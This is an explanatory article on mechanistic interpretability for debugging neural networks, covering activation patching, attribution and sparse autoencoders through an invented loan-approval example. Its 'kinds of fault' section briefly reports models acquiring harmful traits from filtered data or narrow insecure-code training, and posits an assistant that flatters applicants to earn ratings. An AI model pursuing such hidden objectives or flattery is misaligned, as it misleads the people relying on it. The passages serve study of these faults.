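# Finding features, manifolds and circuits in trained neural networks without labels, and using them to debug

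## What it means to debug a neural network from the inside

The developers of a neural network choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs fit the training examples. Nobody writes the resulting program line by line, so when it misbehaves there is no source code to read. Debugging it from the inside means finding the internal origin of the unwanted output and correcting it, either by changing the network directly or by retraining it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice in roughly this way. The tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the components of a trained network do and how they combine to produce its behaviour.

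In an invented example, a bank trains a language model on old loan applications, each paired with a record of whether the borrower repaid. The model takes in the text of a form and outputs one word, "approve" or "decline". The old version of the form puts a colon after each field name ("Income: 52,000"), and the new version puts a vertical bar ("Income | 52,000"). For years only one branch used the old form, in a town where the main employer had closed, and many of its borrowers defaulted. The model has therefore learned to treat the colon as evidence of default, and it declines solvent applicants who use the old form. The bank doesn't know this, and a loan officer notices only that some of the declined applicants look financially sound.

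### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running total at each position, from the bottom of the stack to the top, is called the residual stream.

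Each layer makes two additions to the residual stream. One comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream at the current position. In the bank's model, attention carries the income figure to the last position, where the model outputs its verdict. The other addition comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of many neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

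If $a^l$ and $m^l$ stand for what attention and the MLP add at layer $l$, then $x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$. After the last layer $L$, an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show why the additive design is so convenient for anyone looking for a culprit. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the logits split into a sum:

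$$x^L W_U = x^0 W_U + \sum_{l} a^l W_U + \sum_{l} m^l W_U$$

So the score for "decline" contains a separate term for every attention block and every MLP, and each attention term splits further into one term per head. These terms cover only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may matter mostly because later layers use what it added, and that influence is counted in the later layers' terms.

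The gradient of an output with respect to a number inside the network measures how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. Interpretability researchers also use gradients with respect to activations to estimate how much a unit contributed to an output, which takes little compute. Such an estimate is called an attribution. It assumes the output keeps changing at the rate measured at a single point, so it can be badly off where that rate changes.

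### Searching with and without labels

Suppose the loan officer suspects that the model penalises young applicants. The bank's engineers can collect forms, label them by age, and train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts the label. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about age. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of supervised search finds only concepts that somebody was already looking for and could define well enough to label. The engineers might train successful probes for age, postcode, occupation and marital status and still miss a fault involving colons, because nobody would think to train a probe for them.

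An unsupervised search looks for structure using the activations alone. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few recurring directions. Someone then inspects the inputs on which a unit is most active and works out what they share. In the bank's model, one unit might be active on every old form and on no new one. A person still has to notice that pattern, but no longer has to guess it in advance. This matters a great deal for debugging, because the investigators usually do not know the cause.

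Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish detection and steering tasks, where the concept is an input, from discovery, where it is an output. They use this distinction to explain why sparse autoencoders lose to simple baselines when the concept is known beforehand but still find useful things when it is not. They also argue that imperfect units are tolerable in discovery, because the unit is no longer needed once someone has put the concept into words. The bank can then sort its forms into old and new by hand and count the declines in each pile.

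Researchers have already found structure in a network that nobody would have labelled. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on the idea that networks contain understandable features joined into circuits, describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated them and at first found them confusing.

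The weakness of this approach is that people are good at finding meaning. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can often find a plausible story in the inputs that most activate a direction in activation space, even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily. When a unit looks like an old-form detector, that interpretation is still a hypothesis, and a fairly easy one to come up with.

### Five steps, and how to test a cause

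Debugging roughly means observing a failure, proposing an internal cause, testing the proposal by intervening on the network, repairing the fault, and checking that nothing else broke. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) sets out a similar but longer loop, from diagnosis and localisation through editing or steering to a check for regressions. It begins with saving the weights, random seeds and settings for every failing case, so that the case can be reproduced. The bank would also want a number to watch while it intervenes, such as $d$, the logit for "decline" minus the logit for "approve".

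The bluntest intervention is ablation, which sets a unit to zero or fixes it at its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If $d$ falls when the engineers ablate the suspect unit, something the unit carried favoured a decline. They cannot tell what it was from ablation alone, because ablation removes everything the unit carried.

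Activation patching is more selective. It overwrites an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the inputs "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second with one saved activation pasted in and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for other layers and components. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so only components that handle *which* landmark it is will show an effect.

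The bank can do the same with one declined application typed twice, once with colons and once with bars. If each mark is a single token, the positions line up and only the layout differs. If the engineers instead compared a declined applicant with a different, approved one, the sweep would pick out components that deal with income and occupation as well as those that deal with layout.

The direction of the patch also affects what the test shows. Pasting an old-form activation into the new-form run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the wrongful decline. Pasting a new-form activation into the old-form run tests whether the decline needs the original activation. The results can differ. If two attention heads carry the layout signal and either is enough to cause the decline, the sufficiency test finds both, but the necessity test finds neither when applied to one head at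 a time. Some networks also contain backup heads, which take over when another head is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disrupted component looked less than a third as important as it was.

The remaining test is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or forcing a unit to a chosen value. While the model processes a new form, the engineers could add the suspected "old form" direction at several strengths and see whether $d$ rises. Adding a random direction of the same size is a good control, because a large enough change in any direction may disturb the output.

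Every patch costs another run of the model, which becomes expensive with thousands of units. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual economy, attribution patching. If $u$ is an activation in the current run and $u'$ its replacement, the gradient gives an estimate of the effect of the swap without performing it:

$$\Delta d \approx (u' - u) \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}$$

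The researcher then actually patches the most promising candidates instead of relying on the estimate, because a component with a high attribution score may correlate with the prediction without causing it (*From Attribution to Action*, 2026).

### Kinds of fault

A fault here means an unwanted behaviour together with whatever in the model or its training produces it. The colon is a *spurious cue*, a signal that happened to go with the right answer in the training data. Medical images contain many such cues. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that some networks built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on the font of a hospital's text annotations. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for five chest conditions on whole X-rays and found that the classifiers did better on images with the lungs blacked out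 than on images showing only the lungs. Some of this may reflect real signs of disease, since an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, is visible outside the lungs, but the result is hard to justify for pneumonia, which affects the lungs themselves.

A *defect in the training data* can be as simple as a batch of wrong labels, but it can also be something a careful reader could not see. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a model with harmful tendencies generated plain sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a second model trained on the remaining data could still acquire the harmful tendencies.

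Sometimes a model learns the intended task but also picks up an *unwanted trait that spreads from narrow training*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The trait did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, so the code alone cannot explain it.

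A *hidden objective* is a goal that improves performance in training but differs from the one the developers intended. For example, if the bank trained a chat assistant on customer ratings, the assistant might learn to tell every applicant that their prospects are excellent, because that earns high ratings. A *factual slip* is a single error in an otherwise correct output, such as placing the Colosseum in Paris.

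### Correlation, cause and repair

"We found the unit behind the failure" can mean that the unit is active when the failure occurs, that it causes the failure, or that changing it repairs the failure. Each claim needs its own evidence, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion.

Probes and lists of top-activating inputs show only correlation. Lee and colleagues illustrate how little this settles with a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain only male doctors, and no men who are not doctors. A neuron whose activity makes the Spanish output masculine could be a "doctor" neuron, in which case the model is biased, or a "male" neuron, in which case it is translating correctly. Either kind of neuron would be active on the same training examples. The bank example presents the same difficulty, because the old form and the depressed town always appeared together.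 Only an unusual input, such as an old form from another branch, can show which one the model is using.

Intervening on an activation tests whether it causes the model's output or only correlates with it, and *PatchLens* gives a small example of the difference. Lincroft and colleagues use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations in the middle of the network to roughly translate them into words. At layer 20, the activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives "France" as its top word and "Paris" only as its third. But pasting that activation into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

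Locating an error in a network does not guarantee a way to repair it. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases in which a language model does a long calculation correctly except for one wrong plus or minus sign. In five models, the logit lens showed the sign emerging mostly in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most. In Llama-3.3-70B, on integration by parts, this flipped 21 of 26 incorrect minus signs, but also all 24 correct ones. On matrix determinants, it made 131 of 138 correct minus signs wrong, but none of 72 correct plus signs. Across the whole experiment, a random direction of equal size flipped only 1 of 923 errors. This shows that the "minus" direction did control the sign, but it did not encode whether a minus was a mistake.

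In Microsoft's Phi-4, the intervention flipped only about 4% of the errors, even though the same readout localised them more sharply than in any other model tested. About fifteen layers contributed to the sign, and the wrong sign typically led the right one by a very wide margin.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the edited location is responsible for the behavior. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which edits at a supposedly responsible location worked well, but when the researchers searched for the best possible edit at each location, randomly chosen locations did equally well. The bank could probably turn declines into approvals with a large enough edit to the residual stream at any of many places, but that would not be evidence about the role of colons.

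Once the bank has confirmed the cause, the right fix depends on what else the unit does. The colon also separates field names from entries, and if one unit serves both purposes, ablating it may leave the model unable to tell an income from a phone number. Lee and colleagues consider such side effects a common failing of the features that researchers propose. Retraining on applications retyped in one of the two layouts, chosen at random, would target the association itself but would be more expensive. After either fix, the engineers have to rerun the model on ordinary applications, including those it already judged correctly.

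There is only modest evidence so far that locating the cause of a fault leads to a better repair than simply retraining on corrected examples. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared the two approaches for language-model agents, using human corrections as training data. In a Qwen model, training only the layers that interventions had picked out adjusted 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. The agent then needed slightly more human correction than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.225 against 0.205 on the study's measure) but lost less of its earlier ability. The researchers proposed two rules for predicting which other model families would do better with localised repair, and both rules failed.

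## Features: directions found by sparse autoencoders

An activation in the bank's model might be a list of 4,096 numbers, and we have no reason to expect any one of them to track the layout of a form, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a thought experiment. If we apply a random invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the network computes what it did before, though every coordinate has changed. Engineers looking for an "old form" feature therefore have to consider every direction in the space, and they need some assumption about how the network arranges features.

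### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

Sharkey and colleagues separate the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: concepts combine by vector addition, and the length of a concept's vector represents its intensity. The features can still be complicated functions of the input. For example, a model may need many layers to work out from a form whether an applicant is solvent. The hypothesis covers only how the model stores the result, as a vector of a certain length.

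There are decent reasons to think networks store at least some features as directions. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a feature stored as a direction in a single step, while most other formats would take several layers to decode. Word vectors fit this pattern too, since "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Probes and steering both rely on features being directions, and both often work. Sharkey and colleagues take these successes as evidence for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions. The strong version, in which all concepts are directions, is false for at least some models, and some concepts lie along curves that need more than one dimension.

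Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, but that would include a mixture of "cat" and "car" as well as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any undiscovered chemistry that a model may use to predict protein structures.

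### Three features in two dimensions

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $m$. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this extra room to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues define a representation as being in superposition if $W^\top W$ is not invertible, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. This is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

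The smallest interesting case puts three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later neuron can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results) and setting a negative result to zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The dot product of any two of the three directions is $-\tfrac12$, which gives the following readings.

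| Strengths of the three features | Activation | Dot products | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. When two features are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. So the arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, or roughly one in twenty of the inputs where any feature is active. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs.

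The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Elhage and colleagues describe the training of such a network as a contest between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. For a purely linear network with equally important features, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \left(W_i \cdot W_j\right)^2$$

Leaving out the third feature gives a loss of 1. Keeping all three as unit-length arrows in a triangle gives a loss of $6 \times \tfrac14 = 1.5$. Shortening the arrows can reduce this to 1 but no lower, so in a linear network the triangle is no better than leaving out a feature. With a ReLU, the negative overlaps add no loss when only one feature is active, so the triangle is better.

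Small networks can learn superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions, when the features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial features of varying importance and trained networks to compress five of them into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute whether superposition explains what they see in real neurons.

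### Building a sparse autoencoder

The bank's engineers have the activations but not $W$. They need to find directions $d_i$ such that each activation is the sum of a few of them, with suitable strengths. If any number of directions were allowed, the problem would have no definite answer. In the triangle, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) produce the same activation, because the three arrows cancel when added in equal amounts. Only a preference for sparse explanations selects (1, 1, 0), which uses two arrows instead of three.

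Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and finding the sparsest strengths exactly is intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the answer with a small network of two layers. The encoder computes a strength for every latent in one pass:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\right)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and $b_d$ is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts first. Each row of $W_e$ is a template for one latent, and a negative entry in $b_e$ keeps that latent at zero unless the match is good enough, which removes small amounts of interference. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions:

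$$\hat x = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and both bias vectors to make the following loss small across billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimizing it alone would reveal little about the activations, because an autoencoder with two latents per coordinate, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, can copy any activation perfectly. The second term is an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active latents. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. The constant $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

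Doubling the length of $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty for that latent, and this rescaling could be repeated indefinitely. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing every direction at unit length. They also used the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder, which halves the memory and makes clear which direction belongs to each latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary but multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, which also stops rescaling from lowering the penalty.

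A one-pass encoder can miss feature values that a slower search would find. If an autoencoder uses the triangle's three directions as both encoder and decoder, with no biases, it gives two active features values of 0.5 each and reconstructs an arrow of half the right length. A slower search would find the correct values, (1, 1, 0). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, saw an advantage in the weaker encoder because the layers of a language model also process their inputs in one pass, so a stronger solver might extract features that the model cannot use.

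### How latents differ from other directions

Older methods also find directions without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) returns perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the data vary along them, and cannot return more axes than there are dimensions. It does badly on the triangle because, if the three features are equally common and independent, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so variance doesn't distinguish one pair of axes from another. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the values are statistically independent, which is closer to the idea of a feature, but its standard form also finds no more directions than there are dimensions.

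K-means clustering represents each activation by the nearest of $k$ cluster centres, which are typical activations. This amounts to a dictionary in which exactly one entry is active, always at the same strength, so concepts cannot be added together. If the bank's forms varied in ten independent yes-or-no respects, clustering might need 1,024 centres to cover the combinations, while ten or twenty latents could cover them by addition.

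A probe also has a direction, but it is learned from labels. The engineers' probe for young applicants finds the direction that best separates young applicants' forms from the others. If the young applicants in the sample also tended to rent, that direction may represent both youth and renting. A latent's direction depends instead on patterns that recur across all the activations in the training set.

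### Giving latents names

After training, a latent is a numbered direction with a record of where it was active. A dictionary may contain millions of latents, so researchers use a language model for the first round of interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons. They collected passages on which the latent was active and showed them to GPT-4, which wrote a short description. A language model was then given only the description and some other passages, and predicted how active the latent would be on each token. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

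Cunningham and colleagues print the results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, with no selection. Each description is scored on how well it predicts its latent's activity. The best description, at 0.57, was of a latent for the number 5 that also had low to moderate activity on personal names. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description was useless. Even the top-scoring latent hardly has a single meaning, because it covers both a digit and people's names. A description can therefore score well by listing two unrelated things.

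Templeton and colleagues used a check that took less work. They had Claude 3 Opus rate passages from 0 (the description has nothing to do with the passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text on which the latent is active), a scale given in the fuller text of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). Claude rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to interpret. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well and weak ones less so. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

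This scale measures specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is how reliably the latent is active when the concept is present, and it is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of examples of the concept. Templeton and colleagues did only a basic check, finding that the bridge latent was the most active one on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. This is a serious gap for debugging, because a latent that is active only on old forms, but on only a third of them, would get a perfect specificity score and account for few of the wrongful declines.

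The best way to determine what a latent represents is still to experiment. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent that was active where a Python function used the misspelt variable "rihgt". The researchers tried the same mistake in C and Scheme, and the latent was active there too. It was inactive when the misspelling appeared in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, calls with invalid arguments and writes to a null pointer, so they interpreted it as representing errors in code.

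They tested the latent's effect only after that. When they set it to three times its maximum strength on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. The dictionary had been trained only on activations, with no information about what the model would output, so the agreement between these effects and the earlier interpretation is better evidence than many more matching passages would have been.

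*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls for more than scoring a latent's description on typical passages. It recommends testing each description on hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the concept without belonging to it, and checking whether the same words would fit other latents equally well. If the bank's engineers had a latent described as "old application forms", the hard negatives would include recipes and emails full of colons. The survey also separates descriptions of what activates a latent from descriptions of what the latent does to the output, since a latent can affect the output in ways that the passages that activate it most do not reveal.

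### Measuring a dictionary

Researchers usually report three numbers. The first is the average count of active latents per token, written $L_0$. The second is the variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average. The two numbers trade off against each other, so a comparison between dictionaries means little unless they have a similar $L_0$.

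Explained variance treats all errors alike, and a small error in the wrong direction may ruin the model's output. For the third measure, researchers therefore run the model with the reconstruction $\hat x$ in place of $x$ and record how much worse it gets at predicting text. They often convert the result to a fraction of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

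$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Comparing against this baseline can make a dictionary look much better than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 normally, 10 with its residual stream zeroed, and 2.4 with the dictionary's reconstruction in its place. The dictionary recovers $(10 - 2.4)/(10 - 2) = 95\%$ of the loss, yet an increase of 0.4 could easily separate a strong model from a much smaller one.

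None of these numbers measures whether the latents make sense. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not track how interpretable the latents looked, so they used a mixture of measures that included reading through latents by hand. Sharkey and colleagues point out that making the dictionary ever larger and sparser leads, in the limit, to one latent for every data point, which reconstructs all the data without explaining it.

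### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They took 150 latents from each of several layers and compared their description scores with those of the raw coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. The latents scored much better in the early layers, about the same as ICA by layer 4, and barely better than the alternatives in the last layer. The researchers suspected that part of the decline came from the scoring, because a late feature may be easier to understand from its effect on the output, which the describing model was not given.

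The researchers also tested whether latents isolate a behaviour. The model completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and they patched in latent strengths from a version with Vanessa in place of Bob. They needed fewer patches with latents than with principal components to move the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa version. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity rather than from the extra directions.

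Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, in much more depth. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations. One latent in their main dictionary of 4,096 responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Above a certain activation strength, the share rose to 98%. No neuron responded similarly; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When they forced the latent to its maximum on the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the effect on the text that followed was consistent with the latent representing Arabic script.

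Bricken and colleagues also tested whether such latents reflect the model or only the text. They trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights and found many latents for single tokens, but hardly any others that they could interpret. In a second model, trained from a different random initialization, they found an Arabic latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first Arabic latent. Replacing the MLP's activations with the main dictionary's reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

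A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary can have several in a larger one. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One favoured letters, another favoured digits, and the third, which puzzled the researchers at first, was active on strings that decode to readable text. If a concept splits into finer latents every time the dictionary grows, there is no obvious size at which to stop. Bricken and colleagues were not very worried about this, and suggested that a small dictionary might summarise a large one.

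Templeton and colleagues then tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents were highly abstract. One was active on functions that perform addition, including a function that only calls another function that adds. When the researchers forced this latent to be active while the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 and 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

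About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million, were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 35% in the 4-million-latent dictionary and 2% in the smallest. The eightfold increase from 4 million to 34 million latents therefore raised the number of working latents only from about 2.7 million to about 12 million.

### Repairing the basic design

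The L1 penalty makes every strength too small. Suppose one latent of unit length accounts for an activation whose true strength along it is $a$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so even a perfectly chosen latent under-reports by $\lambda/2$. Researchers call this shrinkage. One answer is the Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, so that the pressure towards sparsity need not reduce the strengths. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. A value below the threshold becomes zero and a value above it passes through unchanged:

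$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the sparsity penalty. This removes the cause of shrinkage and lets the researcher choose $L_0$ directly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it for this purpose in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), where they trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Sharkey and colleagues report that when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

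TopK also assigns the same number of latents, $k$, to every token, although a comma presumably needs fewer than a surname. BatchTopK instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest latent values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. It also estimates a threshold for later use on single inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it had mixed results on how much the reconstructions degraded the model's predictions.

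Dead latents need a separate remedy because a latent that is never active receives no gradient and so can't recover by itself. Bricken and colleagues used resampling: they periodically searched for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) lists resampling alongside the other common approach, an auxiliary loss called AuxK. This loss gives dead latents a gradient again by training them to reconstruct what the live latents miss.

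Splitting is harder to deal with, because the sparsity penalty favors a harmful form of it called feature absorption. Suppose one latent represents "begins with e" and another represents "elephant", with perpendicular directions. On the token "elephant", both should be active at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the elephant latent's direction tilts to include "begins with e", that latent can reconstruct the same activation alone at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore reduces its penalty by keeping the general latent inactive on "elephant", so that latent comes to represent "begins with e, except elephant". In the bank's model, a latent for old forms might fail to activate on those from self-employed applicants because a narrower latent represents them instead. The engineers would ablate the general latent, see no change for those applicants,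 and wrongly conclude that layout had nothing to do with their declines.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, attack this by training several dictionaries inside one another. For sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the loss adds up a reconstruction error for each:

$$\sum_j \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m_j} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

In a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, the first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. If the "begins with e" latent is among them and the "elephant" latent is not, the reconstruction error of this first group increases when "begins with e" fails to fire on "elephant". Broad concepts tend to appear in the early latents and finer ones in the later latents, so researchers can also choose how much detail to look at. Reconstruction is somewhat less accurate overall because the early latents can no longer specialise freely.

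### Open dictionaries and current practice

Training a dictionary takes billions of activations, and the dictionary can be larger than the layer it describes. For the bank's 4,096-number stream, a dictionary with 65,536 latents and separate encoder and decoder weights would have over half a billion weights for a single layer. Most researchers therefore use dictionaries that others have published. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which has JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and another group released Llama Scope, whose dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B use a variant of TopK. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, which covers the Gemma 3 models and uses Matryoshka training.

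Researchers still don't agree on the best way to train a sparse autoencoder, and the evidence Lamsiyah and colleagues collected suggests there may not be one. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ = 20 but only 23.4% with $k$ = 50. A newer method, which sets targets for how often groups of latents should be active, recovered all of them when its targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they did not. Nobody knows the true frequencies in a language model, so it is sensible to train or download several dictionaries with different settings and to distrust a finding that appears in only one.

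Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has addressed narrower problems. Some researchers reduce computation by sharing one dictionary among neighbouring layers. Others vary the number of active latents with the complexity of the input, or train latents to stay steady from one token to the next, because the topic of a passage changes more slowly than its words. The choice of training text also matters a good deal. Specialised sampling helps with rare concepts, and dictionaries trained on general web text often lack a good latent for refusing a harmful request. The bank's engineers would benefit from including many loan applications in both layouts.

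They should also take care when they edit. If they replace an activation with its reconstruction and change one latent at the same time, any effect on the decision mixes the edit with the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation, as Cunningham and colleagues had done in their patching experiments:

$$x' = x + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

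Here $f_i$ is the old strength of latent $i$ and $f'_i$ is the new one. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to capture, so a change in the logit for "decline" comes from the edited latent's direction. The edited activation may still be one that no real application would produce, especially if the engineers set a latent to several times its usual maximum.

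## Neurons: whether the network's own units need decomposing

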